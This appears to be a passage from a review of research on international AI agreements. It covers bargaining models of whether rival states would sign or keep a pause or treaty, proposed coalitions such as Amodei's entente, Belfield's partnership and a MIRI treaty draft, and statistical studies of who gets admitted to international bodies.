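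| Penalty tariff | United States joins | United States stays out | Net effect of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

The tariff makes joining worth $52.3 billion more to the United States. Of this, $15.6 billion is the penalty it avoids, and $36.7 billion is what it gains by taxing imports from countries still outside. That second gain disappears once everyone has joined, and members then have to be kept in by the fear of being the only outsider. Nordhaus estimates that leaving a complete club with a 2% tariff would cost the United States $10 billion a year.

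A penalty is credible when the countries imposing it profit from it. Refusing to sell chips is less credible because the seller loses the sale. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a proposal under which states that meet international standards would restrict trade in AI products with states that don't. The arrangement resembles Nordhaus's club, but its members would lose business by imposing the penalty.

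Nordhaus fixes the rules first and then asks who joins, so his participation figures don't show who would write the rules. He does calculate the carbon price each region would prefer. If a ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide and the tariff is 5%, South Africa would prefer $9, China $14, the United States $28 and the EU $38. South Africa would still accept $18 rather than have no agreement. Many different agreements could therefore attract the same members, and he leaves open which one negotiators would choose. In 69 of the 600 combinations of region and rules that include a tariff, the region ends up worse off than if no club existed, much like the reluctant state in Gruber's theory.

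### Would rivals enter an AI agreement?

A coalition can also reward its members instead of penalising outsiders. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, compared rewards and penalties in an early model of an AI race. Developers who skip safety precautions move faster but risk a disaster, and cautious developers can spend resources either to slow them down or to speed up others who are cautious. If skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast, their formulas imply that private and common interests conflict only when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range everyone is better off moving fast, so punishment holds back useful work, while rewards do not.

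More recent models deal with states, usually two of them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of China's and expects signatories' incentives to depend heavily on that gap, but does not put numbers on the incentives. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, do. They study a treaty that states would verify through a security processor attached to each AI chip. Keeping the treaty is worth 1 to each side. Winning a race is worth U(W), while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. A state keeps the treaty if

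U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

where P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and P(W | D) is the chance that a state which breaks the treaty first goes on to win. With U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 10%, a state needs at least a 74% chance of winning before cheating pays. It also follows from the inequality that once P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W), a third in this example, no lead is large enough to justify a race. (Aarne and Petrie give this bound as 1/U(W), which does not follow.)

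They treat the decision to enter as the same game with unequal starting points. They argue that a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still join for plausible values. With their own example values, however, the leader would not join, because racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, slightly more than the treaty's 1. The leader would join if P(doom) were above about 17%, or if the other side made concessions that raised the treaty's value to the leader above 1.08. Racing is worth only 0.27 to the laggard, so it could concede a great deal and still gain. In this model, a lead in capability gives a country influence over the treaty's terms before anyone has signed.

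Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a different conclusion about which side holds out. They model a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. Each of two states either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Losing control of the technology costs both states C. If its rival is pausing, a state also pauses when

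C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (rival's chance of winning) − 1

Here, s is the safety level of a state that races, which is 0.85, and the rival's chance is the one it would have if both made the same choice. B equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

For two equal states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, both race if their governments consider losing control less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these two thresholds, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause, and both a mutual pause and a mutual race are stable. Lowering W to 0.7 or raising σ to 0.2 roughly halves the lower threshold.

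If one state instead has an 80% chance of winning, it will match a pause once C is above 0.04. The laggard will not do so until C reaches about 3.1, because racing against a leader who has paused raises its chance of winning from 20% to 53%. For a narrow range of values of C just below 3.1, the leader pauses while the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion.

The two models disagree about which side is reluctant to sign because they assume different agreements. Aarne and Petrie's treaty is equally good for both sides, so the leader gives up an advantage by signing it. Roussel and colleagues' moratorium preserves the ranking, which means the laggard loses its chance to catch up. To get both sides to sign, negotiators would have to find terms between these two. Which model best describes a real negotiation depends on how the draft agreement would change the gap between leader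 and laggard.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes that neither state will pause. In its model, a state's payoff is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses. But the payoff has no term for catastrophe, and the conclusion follows almost directly from that omission.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two rivals would keep paying to verify a voluntary pause. The pause can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter secret advances costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. Because computing power keeps growing, a side that cheats could reach the frozen frontier sooner each month. A follower that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 by month 24. In Gan's example, cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the catch-up time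 falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. Even while a pause is possible, a race by both sides is also an equilibrium.

Gan also finds that a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A coalition that offers chips to persuade a rival to sign therefore also makes that rival's promise harder to police. More participants probably make a pause harder as well. Based on earlier work on AI races, Roussel and colleagues expect that additional states able to build superintelligence would shrink the range in which pausing is rational.

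### Where the assumptions fail

None of these payoffs is measured. In Aarne and Petrie's model, raising U(W) from 1.5 to 2 lowers the minimum chance of winning that makes cheating worthwhile from 74% to 56%, and nobody knows which value a government has in mind. Governments also have good reason to exaggerate how well they would do without an agreement. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from losing control as a fact both states share, though they argue that governments increasingly see it as severe. Part of their evidence is that 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but signing committed governments to very little, so it is a poor guide to what they would give up.

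Shapley's shares make sense as a division of gains only if members can transfer those gains to each other, but Nordhaus rules out such side payments because they can make a coalition unstable. If three countries share a surplus of 300 equally and a majority decides the split, two of them can vote for 110 each and leave the third with 80, and another majority can then overturn that. AI coalitions routinely use side payments, as when the Emirates offered money and energy for chips. A leading state can use them to win over a reluctant one, but so can a rival coalition.

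The models also depend on states believing the threats. Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and proposes that the treaty amend trade law to prohibit retaliation. China's controls on rare earths show that an outsider may also have something to withhold. In Gan's model, a government that discovers cheating resumes development because its strategic position is assumed to be worth the extra risk. If the other side doubts that it would resume, even excellent monitoring will not deter cheating.

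Finally, most of the models leave out companies. Suppose N's government in the original three-state example cannot command its machine maker, so denial needs the consent of both. Four players are then necessary and each has 1/4 of the power, which gives N as a country half instead of a third. A government may therefore gain from being unable to command its own companies. If it can forbid the sale, the company no longer counts as a player, much as with SWIFT over the Iranian banks. Of the AI models above, only Han and colleagues' includes developers as players, and it has no governments.

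## Proposed coalitions: who would be let in and who would decide

Bargaining models take a coalition's rules as given, but a few people have tried to write the rules down. No government has adopted any of their proposals, so they can show whether a set of rules is coherent and who would hold power if everyone followed it, but not what states would do.

The best-known plan comes from Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic. His October 2024 essay described an "entente" of democracies that would secure the chip supply chain, build powerful AI quickly and keep rivals from doing the same. Its members would use their lead to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to other countries in return for support, until even their adversaries preferred that bargain to competing. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Amodei published in June 2026, keeps most of this plan but would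 also require members to test dangerous models under compatible rules and adopt safeguards against using AI for repression at home.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together, mainly because of the cost. If past trends hold, a single training run in 2030 could need a five-gigawatt data centre and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

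*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to stop the race to build superintelligence. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. It would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be moved into monitored facilities.

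| | Amodei | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Like-minded democracies | The United States and democratic allies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth | The United States and China lead |
| Entry test | Shared values at first, later a willingness to meet the coalition's standards | Alliance with the United States, plus money or resources | Acceptance of the treaty, with no accession procedure |
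| Benefits | Chips, chipmaking equipment, joint defence | Use of the jointly trained models | The right to own and buy AI chips under supervision |
| Duties | Deny chips to adversaries, control dangerous models, reject AI repression | Share costs, meet strict security rules | Stop large training runs and some research, admit inspectors |
| Voting | Not specified | The United States decides after consulting the others | Consensus of an Executive Council, no vote for other parties |
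| Penalties for members | Not specified | Not specified | Extra monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions, in the last resort military action |
| Path for rivals | Open to any state that meets the standards | Excluded, though verification agreements are possible | China is inside from the start |

### Getting in

Amodei does not say who would judge whether a country qualifies. He does say that every member would keep full authority over its own affairs, which is hard to reconcile with a working embargo. If one member thinks Vietnam has met the standards and another disagrees, the first may still want to sell Vietnam chips. If it is allowed to, the coalition cannot deny chips to any country that a single member is willing to supply. Otherwise, somebody else is deciding what that member exports. The coalition would therefore need a common list of who is in. The United States is best placed to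 enforce one because its export rules reach furthest, so leaving the voting rules unspecified favours Washington.

The timing of entry also matters, because founding democracies could help write the standards that later entrants would have to meet. Amodei wants the coalition to make it "less and less attractive to be outside it", so his policy goal is the worsening outside option that Gruber's theory describes.

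Belfield's allies would have more to bargain with, at least before they join. The United States needs Dutch, Taiwanese, Korean and Japanese suppliers, and could use British and Canadian researchers and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. If Washington tried to shut its allies out, they could in principle pool these resources in their own project. Belfield points to reports that the European Commission was considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years. He also recognises that this threat is weakened by the East Asian allies' reliance on the United States for defence against China.

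Scher and colleagues have the opposite problem, because their treaty fails if anyone capable stays out. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. So they want every state to join, and expect the two countries to bring in nearly all of them with security guarantees and supervised access to chips, or with sanctions if those are not enough. Membership would be easy to get, but a seat on the Executive Council would be hard to get because adding one would change the treaty's governance and so require an amendment that both founders accept.

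### Deciding inside an American-led partnership

Belfield considers giving every participant a veto, giving each state one vote, or weighting votes by contribution as the International Monetary Fund does. Each option risks gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He thinks the United States would more likely make the decisions itself and notify or consult the others, who could still complain or leave.

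Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter, which American companies developed with money from several allies. The foreign partners fell into three tiers, which reflected how much they paid, how much technology they received, whether their companies could bid for subcontracts, and their place in the queue for aircraft. Belfield does not draft tiers for AI. If an AI partnership adopted similar tiers, rich allies would get earlier and fuller access than poor ones, but a high tier would not by itself give a country a vote. Paying does not guarantee a place either. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey, a paying partner, from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles.

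The allies' main protection is that they could withdraw, and Belfield expects this to keep American decisions within limits most of them accept. But that protection would weaken as the project grew. The computing clusters would be in the United States, with American agencies in charge of security. Later, chipmakers might sell their best chips to the partnership first, or even exclusively. An ally that left then would lose machines it had helped pay for and might be unable to buy replacements. A government that wanted lasting influence would therefore need to get its terms in writing before it paid.

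Hardware could give allies a stronger say than consultation does. In a separate proposal on chip security, Belfield describes chips that begin a large training run only after several parties have approved it cryptographically, which he compares to distributing a veto. If the partnership's clusters used such chips, each ally holding a key could block a run. He does not suggest this for the partnership, and Washington would have little reason to offer it unless an ally that supplies something essential, such as the Netherlands, insisted.

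Some treaty proposals would centralise development further. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, several would allow training above a certain size only in one joint international laboratory. One of them, by Tolga Bilge, sets that limit at 10^23 operations and prohibits all training above 2.5 × 10^25. A vote in the only laboratory allowed to do this training would be worth much more than a vote in one of several, so the dispute over how to allocate votes would be harder to settle.

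### Deciding under a treaty led by two rivals

Of the three proposals, only the draft by Scher and colleagues has detailed voting rules. The Executive Council appoints the head of a technical body that tracks chips and approves training. Council decisions require consensus, and each Council member can veto what the technical body does. With two members, each has half the power and all other parties have none. Adding a third state on the same terms would reduce each founder's share to a third, so the founders would have no reason to admit another state unless they needed something it controlled.

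An ordinary party such as the Netherlands would lose the leverage it has from licensing ASML's exports, because chipmaking equipment could not move even between two parties unless the whole Council agreed. ASML would need permission from both Washington and Beijing to sell a machine to Samsung. A French company would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site to train a model with 10^23 operations.

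In return, an ordinary party would get modest rights. It would have a representative in the division that decides which research to restrict, though the Council could overrule that division. It could request inspections, propose amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The Council might invite it to join a debate, but it could not vote. It would not have to contribute to the regular budget, which only Council members would fund. Taiwan might not be a party. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

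China would gain the most compared with its position today. Sales of AI chips between parties would be approved by default, so American controls on chip exports to China would largely end. The United States would give up its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, but it would gain a veto over larger Chinese training runs, and both countries would gain power over all others.

The two founders would also be hard to discipline. Inspecting a suspected site requires the Council's consensus, so either founder could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by giving each founder all of the technical body's information and letting it run its own intelligence efforts. It also lets any party take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes, against a project that threatens to produce superintelligence. The Council would review these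 actions afterwards. Few parties, however, have the means to use this right against a great power.

A state leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. For South Korea, that would mean losing its most valuable industry. The Council could also amend the treaty without the consent of the other parties. A state with real leverage over the supply chain would therefore be unwise to sign before it had a Council seat. Scher and colleagues say negotiators would have to settle the Council's membership, and they expect that states with leverage over AI development may get seats.

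### What states without frontier AI are offered

Most countries neither have frontier models nor control a chokepoint. A coalition can win them over by sharing the benefits of AI, such as access to models, chips or new medicines. Amodei suggests that members coordinate to bring such benefits to developing countries, and that common rules for approving drugs could speed up the testing of drugs that AI helps discover. Scher and colleagues propose offering continued use of existing AI on monitored chips. Their preamble follows that of the NPT, which promises all its parties the peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

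Belfield distinguishes two reasons for sharing the benefits of AI. The first is fairness, since people everywhere bear some of the risk from AI and so have a claim on the benefits. The second is exchange, as in the Nagoya Protocol, a biodiversity agreement under which countries provide genetic resources in return for a share of what companies make from them. A country without frontier AI might similarly offer training data or commit to preventing misuse on its territory. Belfield leaves open how much bargaining power this would give the country.

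A country that supplies something in return has much more influence than one that receives a gift, because it can threaten to stop if the terms get worse. Supplying data seems to give a country little leverage, since developers have already collected much of the public internet without asking governments. Helping to prevent misuse probably gives it more, because a coalition that fears an AI-assisted biological attack needs the cooperation of police and health authorities in places it doesn't govern.

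A competing offer would help too. *2028*, published in May 2026 by Amodei's company, Anthropic, describes two futures for AI competition with China. In the one Anthropic wants to avoid, Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries, running second-tier models that are cheap and good enough. Governments there would then have an alternative to American AI. Anthropic recommends that Washington promote exports of American AI now, partly to keep Chinese companies from gaining that foothold. If this works, these countries might get better technology sooner, but with less say over its terms.

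### Does a coalition of democracies speed up a dangerous race?

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, attacked the entente the same month Amodei proposed it. He argued that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than humans, and that companies are likely to build it before anyone learns how. The side that won the race would then be the first to lose control of its AI, and its haste would make its rivals hurry too. Tegmark proposed that the United States and China each impose safety standards on their own companies, out of self-interest, and then press other countries to do the same. The last step resembles the treaty that Scher and colleagues later drafted.

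Anthropic answers that a close race is the most dangerous kind, because companies skip precautions and governments hesitate to regulate when competitors are level. It notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In its preferred future, tighter export controls and a crackdown on the copying of American models give democracies a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. That lead would leave time for safety work and setting norms, and would attract partners, whose markets and support would extend it. Anthropic favours safety talks with China, but thinks they would go best from a position of strength.

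Both arguments could be right about different periods. A wide lead may reduce the pressure on whoever holds it, but trying to gain one increases the pressure on everyone until the attempt succeeds. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the American lead was several months or more, so the coalition would be tightening its controls during years of the close competition that Anthropic considers dangerous. A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety. Amodei's design does not require members to slow down once they are ahead, although his proposed domestic rules would let a government block a model that failed its tests.

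The disagreement depends largely on how long it would take to learn to control superintelligence. If a year or two of careful work is enough, the lead Anthropic describes might suffice. Scher and colleagues think the work might take decades, longer than any plausible lead, so they want a treaty that could last that long.

Aarne and Petrie's model gives some support to Anthropic's claim about negotiating from strength, but in the model a large enough lead can also make the leader unwilling to sign. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls it recommends, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter article, accuses the company of being unwilling to consider contradictory evidence. Anthropic's paper does address one common objection, that export controls push China to build its own chip industry faster. It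 cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, but the objection is mainly about later years.

In the 2028 scenario Anthropic prefers, "democracies" set the rules, but all the frontier laboratories are in the United States. If influence over norms comes from having the best models, as the paper argues, the United States would have most of it.

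### Should the institutions be universal?

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an article for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) objects to whom Amodei would leave out of the coalition. Ryan points out that Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons but omits the institutions governments built to manage them. The NPT and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections covered rivals as well as friends. Ryan argues that a pathogen designed with AI would not stop at the coalition's borders, and that inspectors need access wherever the danger is, not only where governments already trust each other. States are also more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to open talks on verification and the states most exposed to biological and cyber attacks to have a central role in setting standards. Under this proposal, a body wider than any one coalition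 would have the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

A defender of the coalition can reply that a universal agreement without enforcement is worse than none, because careful states would comply while others would not. Ryan concedes that verification is hard, noting that talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft after years of work. Ryan takes this as a reason to start early. Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, agreed its model for inspections only in the early 1970s. A similar delay would be far too long for AI.

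The nuclear record supports both sides to some extent. The NPT has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues observe that it generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built weapons, and North Korea left. The treaty also treats its members unequally, allowing five states to keep their weapons while asking the rest to do without. Suppliers of nuclear technology also formed a closed group to control exports, so universal and exclusive bodies have existed side by side.

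Ryan's point about legitimacy applies even more strongly to the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues than to Amodei's coalition. The treaty would cover every country, as Ryan wants, but give only two of them a vote. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that the rules must change quickly as AI changes, and that nothing will work unless both leading powers accept it. Ryan would let many more states help write the standards, but does not explain what the wider body could do if the United States or China refused to let it examine a model.

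## Statistical studies: who is admitted and who is left out

Political scientists have studied whom governments admit to the international bodies they set up. Most of the statistics are about membership rather than influence, because membership is much easier to count. The largest study concerns economic organisations, not AI, but their members faced a similar choice between the most useful partners and the friendliest ones.

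### Allies get in more easily

In *The forces of attraction* (2020), the political scientists Davis and Pratt collected membership records for 231 international organisations with economic tasks, from 1949 to 2014. To focus on cases where members had a real choice, they left out organisations that accept any applicant, such as the Universal Postal Union. They also left out pairings of a regional organisation with a state outside its territory, such as the African Union and Sweden. This left 570,695 observations, each a combination of a state, an organisation and a year. The state was a member in 36.9% of them.

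They measured a state's political closeness to an organisation mainly by the share of the organisation's members that were its formal allies. They also recorded whether the state was allied with the member with the largest economy, how closely its whole set of alliances resembled those of the members, and how similarly it voted to them at the UN. They estimated the probability of membership from the previous year's alliances, holding constant trade with the members, income, democracy, distance, deadly military disputes and several other factors.

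When the share of an organisation's members allied with a state rises from the average of 15% to 42%, the state's probability of membership rises from 35% to 41%. An alliance with the largest economy adds 12 percentage points, about as much as allying with half of the other members. For trade, ties to the average member matter more than ties to the largest economy. States that vote similarly to members at the UN are also more likely to belong. On this evidence, a state that wants to join a coalition dominated by one power would do better to court that power than the other members.

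Alliances and memberships might both result from something else, such as geography. To get closer to the cause, Davis and Pratt looked at 68 states that gained or lost at least ten alliances in one year, as Turkey did when it joined NATO in 1952. Over the next five years, these states were more likely to join organisations that included their new allies and less likely to join those of their former allies. Geography cannot explain this pattern, but a change in economic policy might, since a government may change its policy when it changes sides. Davis and Pratt acknowledge that causal effects are hard to identify from such data.

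They also estimate that geopolitics accounts for 44% of membership decisions. They fitted two models at once, one based on alliances and one on trade, and treated each observation as a mixture of the two. In their illustration, Turkey's possible membership of the EU in 2010 might be 25% geopolitical and 75% economic. The estimate is the average geopolitical weight over all observations (44.1%), not the share of states admitted because of their alliances. The observations include every year in which a state stayed a member, and any motive other than alliances or trade has to go into one of the two models or their shared control variables. If ties to the largest economy replace ties to the average member, the estimate becomes 56.0%, so "about half" is as precise as the evidence allows. The estimate stays near 42% after the Cold War, and is about 30% for democracies and 51% for other states.

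### Rules that leave room for favourites

Davis (2025), in *Who Joins the Club?*, attributes the pattern to how founders write accession rules, which are often deliberately vague. Few organisations check candidates against fixed conditions, and most let existing members vote. Members can then admit a friend on easy terms and ask a rival for more concessions, or keep it waiting, without openly breaking any rule. Her 2023 book, *Discriminatory Clubs*, supports this with a survey of founding charters, which tend to leave the choice of new members to existing ones.

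The United States, for instance, encouraged other members of the postwar trade regime to admit Japan without requiring it to remove substantial trade barriers. It also backed South Korea's entry to the OECD despite Korean reservations about opening the country's financial markets, and it has used its veto over Iran's entry to the World Trade Organization as leverage in nuclear talks. Davis and Pratt give two reasons for this behavior. First, economic gains can pay for armies, so it is safer to share them with allies. Second, a powerful state can trade membership for political support, and its promise is convincing because members are difficult to expel.

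One of their results does not fit the explanation well. About a third of the organisations require a supermajority, unanimity or a special committee's approval to admit a state, and alliances matter less in these. Davis counts such votes among the devices that give members discretion, which would suggest that alliances should matter more. Perhaps a demanding vote lets a candidate's rivals block it as easily as its friends can promote it. The study measures how demanding the vote is but not how vague the criteria are, so it does not show whether clearer criteria would reduce favouritism.

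It also records membership but not applications, so a state missing from an organisation may have been refused or may never have applied. Separate work on the trade regime, which Davis and Pratt cite, found that political alignment affects both who applies and how negotiations go.

Applying these findings to AI takes some caution, because the sample ends in 2014 and contains only organisations with a formal charter, which excludes partnerships based on a declaration, like Pax Silica. Still, alliances matter more when states found an organisation than when they enlarge it, which may be relevant because most AI coalitions are very young. Alliances also matter more than twice as much in security organisations as in economic ones. They matter least in environmental organisations, which restrict harmful activities and have few benefits to give allies. This suggests that a coalition that distributes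 chips would favour allies more than one that only restricts dangerous models, though nobody has tested this.

These findings add to the selection problem, because an alliance can bring a state both membership and influence. If American allies join a coalition more easily and also get better chip licences, members will have better access to chips than outsiders of equal power even if membership has no effect. To isolate the effect of membership, a researcher would have to compare members with allies that stayed out. Davis and Pratt give the same warning about the claim that shared membership keeps the peace, since states that already have common security interests tend to join the same organisations.

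When a coalition picks members for their alliances rather than because they already agree with its rules, the rules have more scope to change what those members do.

### How many states are in the AI bodies

For AI itself, the best-known count comes from the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert advisory body. The experts counted how many of seven non-UN initiatives each UN member had taken part in. The seven were the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI, a group founded mostly by rich countries), a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. EU or African Union membership alone did not count as taking part.

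Seven states were in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 2 were in six, 5 in five, 7 in four, 10 in three, 23 in two and 21 in one. The remaining 118 of the UN's 193 members were in none. These were 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe. None belonged to the UN's group of Western states.

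The count of seven states in all seven initiatives depends on the choice of sample. These states are the G7, and one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so no other state could have been in all seven. Without that statement, the two states that were in six would also be in every initiative, raising the count to nine. The count of 118 states in none is more robust, because removing the G7 statement doesn't change it. It does depend on leaving out regional strategies and the UN's own texts, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which all of UNESCO's members adopted. The experts were also arguing for new UN bodies, and low participation in initiatives outside the UN supports that argument.

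The count stops in mid-2024, and including later texts would change it. Natorski reports that more than 60 countries, including China, India and Brazil, endorsed the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. If Paris were added as the eighth initiative, at most five states would be in all of them, and the United States, which has the strongest AI companies, would not be among them. Its absence would be poor evidence that it had lost influence, because a powerful state can choose to stay out of a text it dislikes, while other states are absent because nobody invited them.

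Some of the 118 states outside the seven sampled initiatives also take part in other groups. China and Zambia lead a UN group on building AI capacity, which has about 80 participating countries by Natorski's figures. Only 75 states were in any of the sampled initiatives, so at least five of the 80 must come from the 118, and probably far more do.

*The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence* (2025), by Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg, is broader, covering more than a hundred institutions. A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that deal with the same subject, with none in charge. Geith's earlier conference paper, *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, proposes to describe one by its scale, diversity, density and hierarchy, using data for 2015 to 2024. The 2025 study found no hierarchy among the AI institutions, a concentration in Europe, and only weak specialisation,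 according to a summary in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), by Guey, Bougault and colleagues. If many bodies do much the same work, exclusion from one of them should harm a state less than losing access to the only supplier of a machine. This gives some reason to expect membership to matter less in rule-making than in supply chains.

### Fifteen AI bodies on one map

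Guey and colleagues, at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, chose fifteen prominent bodies and texts to represent the West, the UN, the regions of the Global South, and China. They wanted to see where WAICO would fit among the fifteen.

They coded each case in four ways. Entry records the condition for getting in, which may be shared values, capability, location, or merely being a state. Breadth runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a universal body. Formal structure is a score out of five, which rises by one if a body has published its charter, and by one more for each of four other things: permanent staff, its own budget, a voting procedure and a clear line between members and outsiders. Orientation measures what the body stands for. The coders gave each text 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles, and combined five of them:

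orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

| Body or text | Entry | Orientation | Breadth | Formal structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | open | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement (large emerging economies) | club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | open | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| African Union strategy | regional | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
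| UNESCO recommendation | open | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | open | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| ASEAN guide | regional | 0.0 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Seoul summit | club | −0.5 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Bletchley summit | club | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| GPAI | values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| OECD principles | capability | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima process (a code for AI developers) | values | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
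| Council of Europe convention | values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

The EU's AI Act is the easiest case to work through. Its score of −2.0 is the lowest the formula allows, so only one set of marks can produce it:

(0 + 0 + 0) − (1 + 1) = −2.0

The Act got full marks for rights and safety and nothing for the rest.

WAICO's +2.0 could come from several combinations. The action plan that China published when it proposed the organisation lists respect for sovereignty, a development orientation, open cooperation, and safety and controllability among its principles. Full marks for those four and none for rights would give

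(1 + 1 + 1) − (0 + 1) = +2.0

On this reading, the plan stresses safety as much as the AI Act does, but the two differ in everything else. Half marks for both rights and safety would give the same total. A single total therefore does not show whether a body neglects safety, neglects rights or partly neglects both, and a government deciding whether to join would want to know this.

Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organisation combines universal membership and a focus on development with no values test. Only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative, a declaration rather than an organisation, fall in that part of their map. Western bodies have narrower membership and stress rights and safety. None of the eight Western cases puts development at the centre, while six of the other seven do. WAICO, the 2023 initiative and the BRICS statement share the lowest score for formal structure.

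### Testing the coding

UNESCO's recommendation is the main difficulty for that conclusion. It has open entry, the maximum breadth, the top mark for development and an orientation of +1.0, compared with +1.5 for China's 2023 initiative. The corner is empty of existing organisations only if its boundary falls between those two scores. Half a point is the smallest difference a coder can record, so a mark one step lower for rights would give UNESCO the same orientation as the Chinese initiative.

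The formula is also lopsided, because it adds three principles and subtracts two. A text with full marks for all five scores +1.0, which looks mildly pro-sovereignty even though the text is balanced. Subtracting the average of the two from the average of the three would correct this and give a range of −1 to +1. UNESCO would move to 0, if full marks for all five are how it got its score, and WAICO would move to +0.5 on the marks above. The gap between them would be slightly larger relative to the scale, so the correction helps Guey and colleagues' case.

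The studies find that bodies which screen members for shared values also tend to emphasise rights. Part of this link comes from the method, because a founding text's statement that members share a commitment to human rights can be counted both as an entry test and as an emphasis on rights. Coders may similarly have counted an invitation to all states both as open admission and as an emphasis on openness.

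Entry is hard to code. The published table codes three cases as "club", which is not among the codes listed in the paper's method. A bigger problem is that Natorski classifies the G7 process, the OECD principles, the Council of Europe convention, GPAI and the AI summits as open, because other states can adhere later. The Hiroshima process has a friends group of 54 states, including Laos and Vietnam, and nine non-members of the OECD have adhered to its principles. When these six cases are recoded as open, the average orientation of open bodies falls from +1.1 to −0.2, and the link between open entry and development disappears.

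The two classifications differ because one is based on who wrote a text and the other on who may sign it. The first is narrower and more useful for studying influence over wording. Laos can support the G7's code for AI developers, but the G7 adopted that code before its group of friends existed, so joining the group could not have given Laos a say in what the G7 adopted.

The breadth score seems to measure how widely a body looks for members rather than how many it has. GPAI scores 0.50 with 29 members, while the African Union scores 0.33 with 55. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that other readers might score cases differently, and they did not test whether independent coders would agree.

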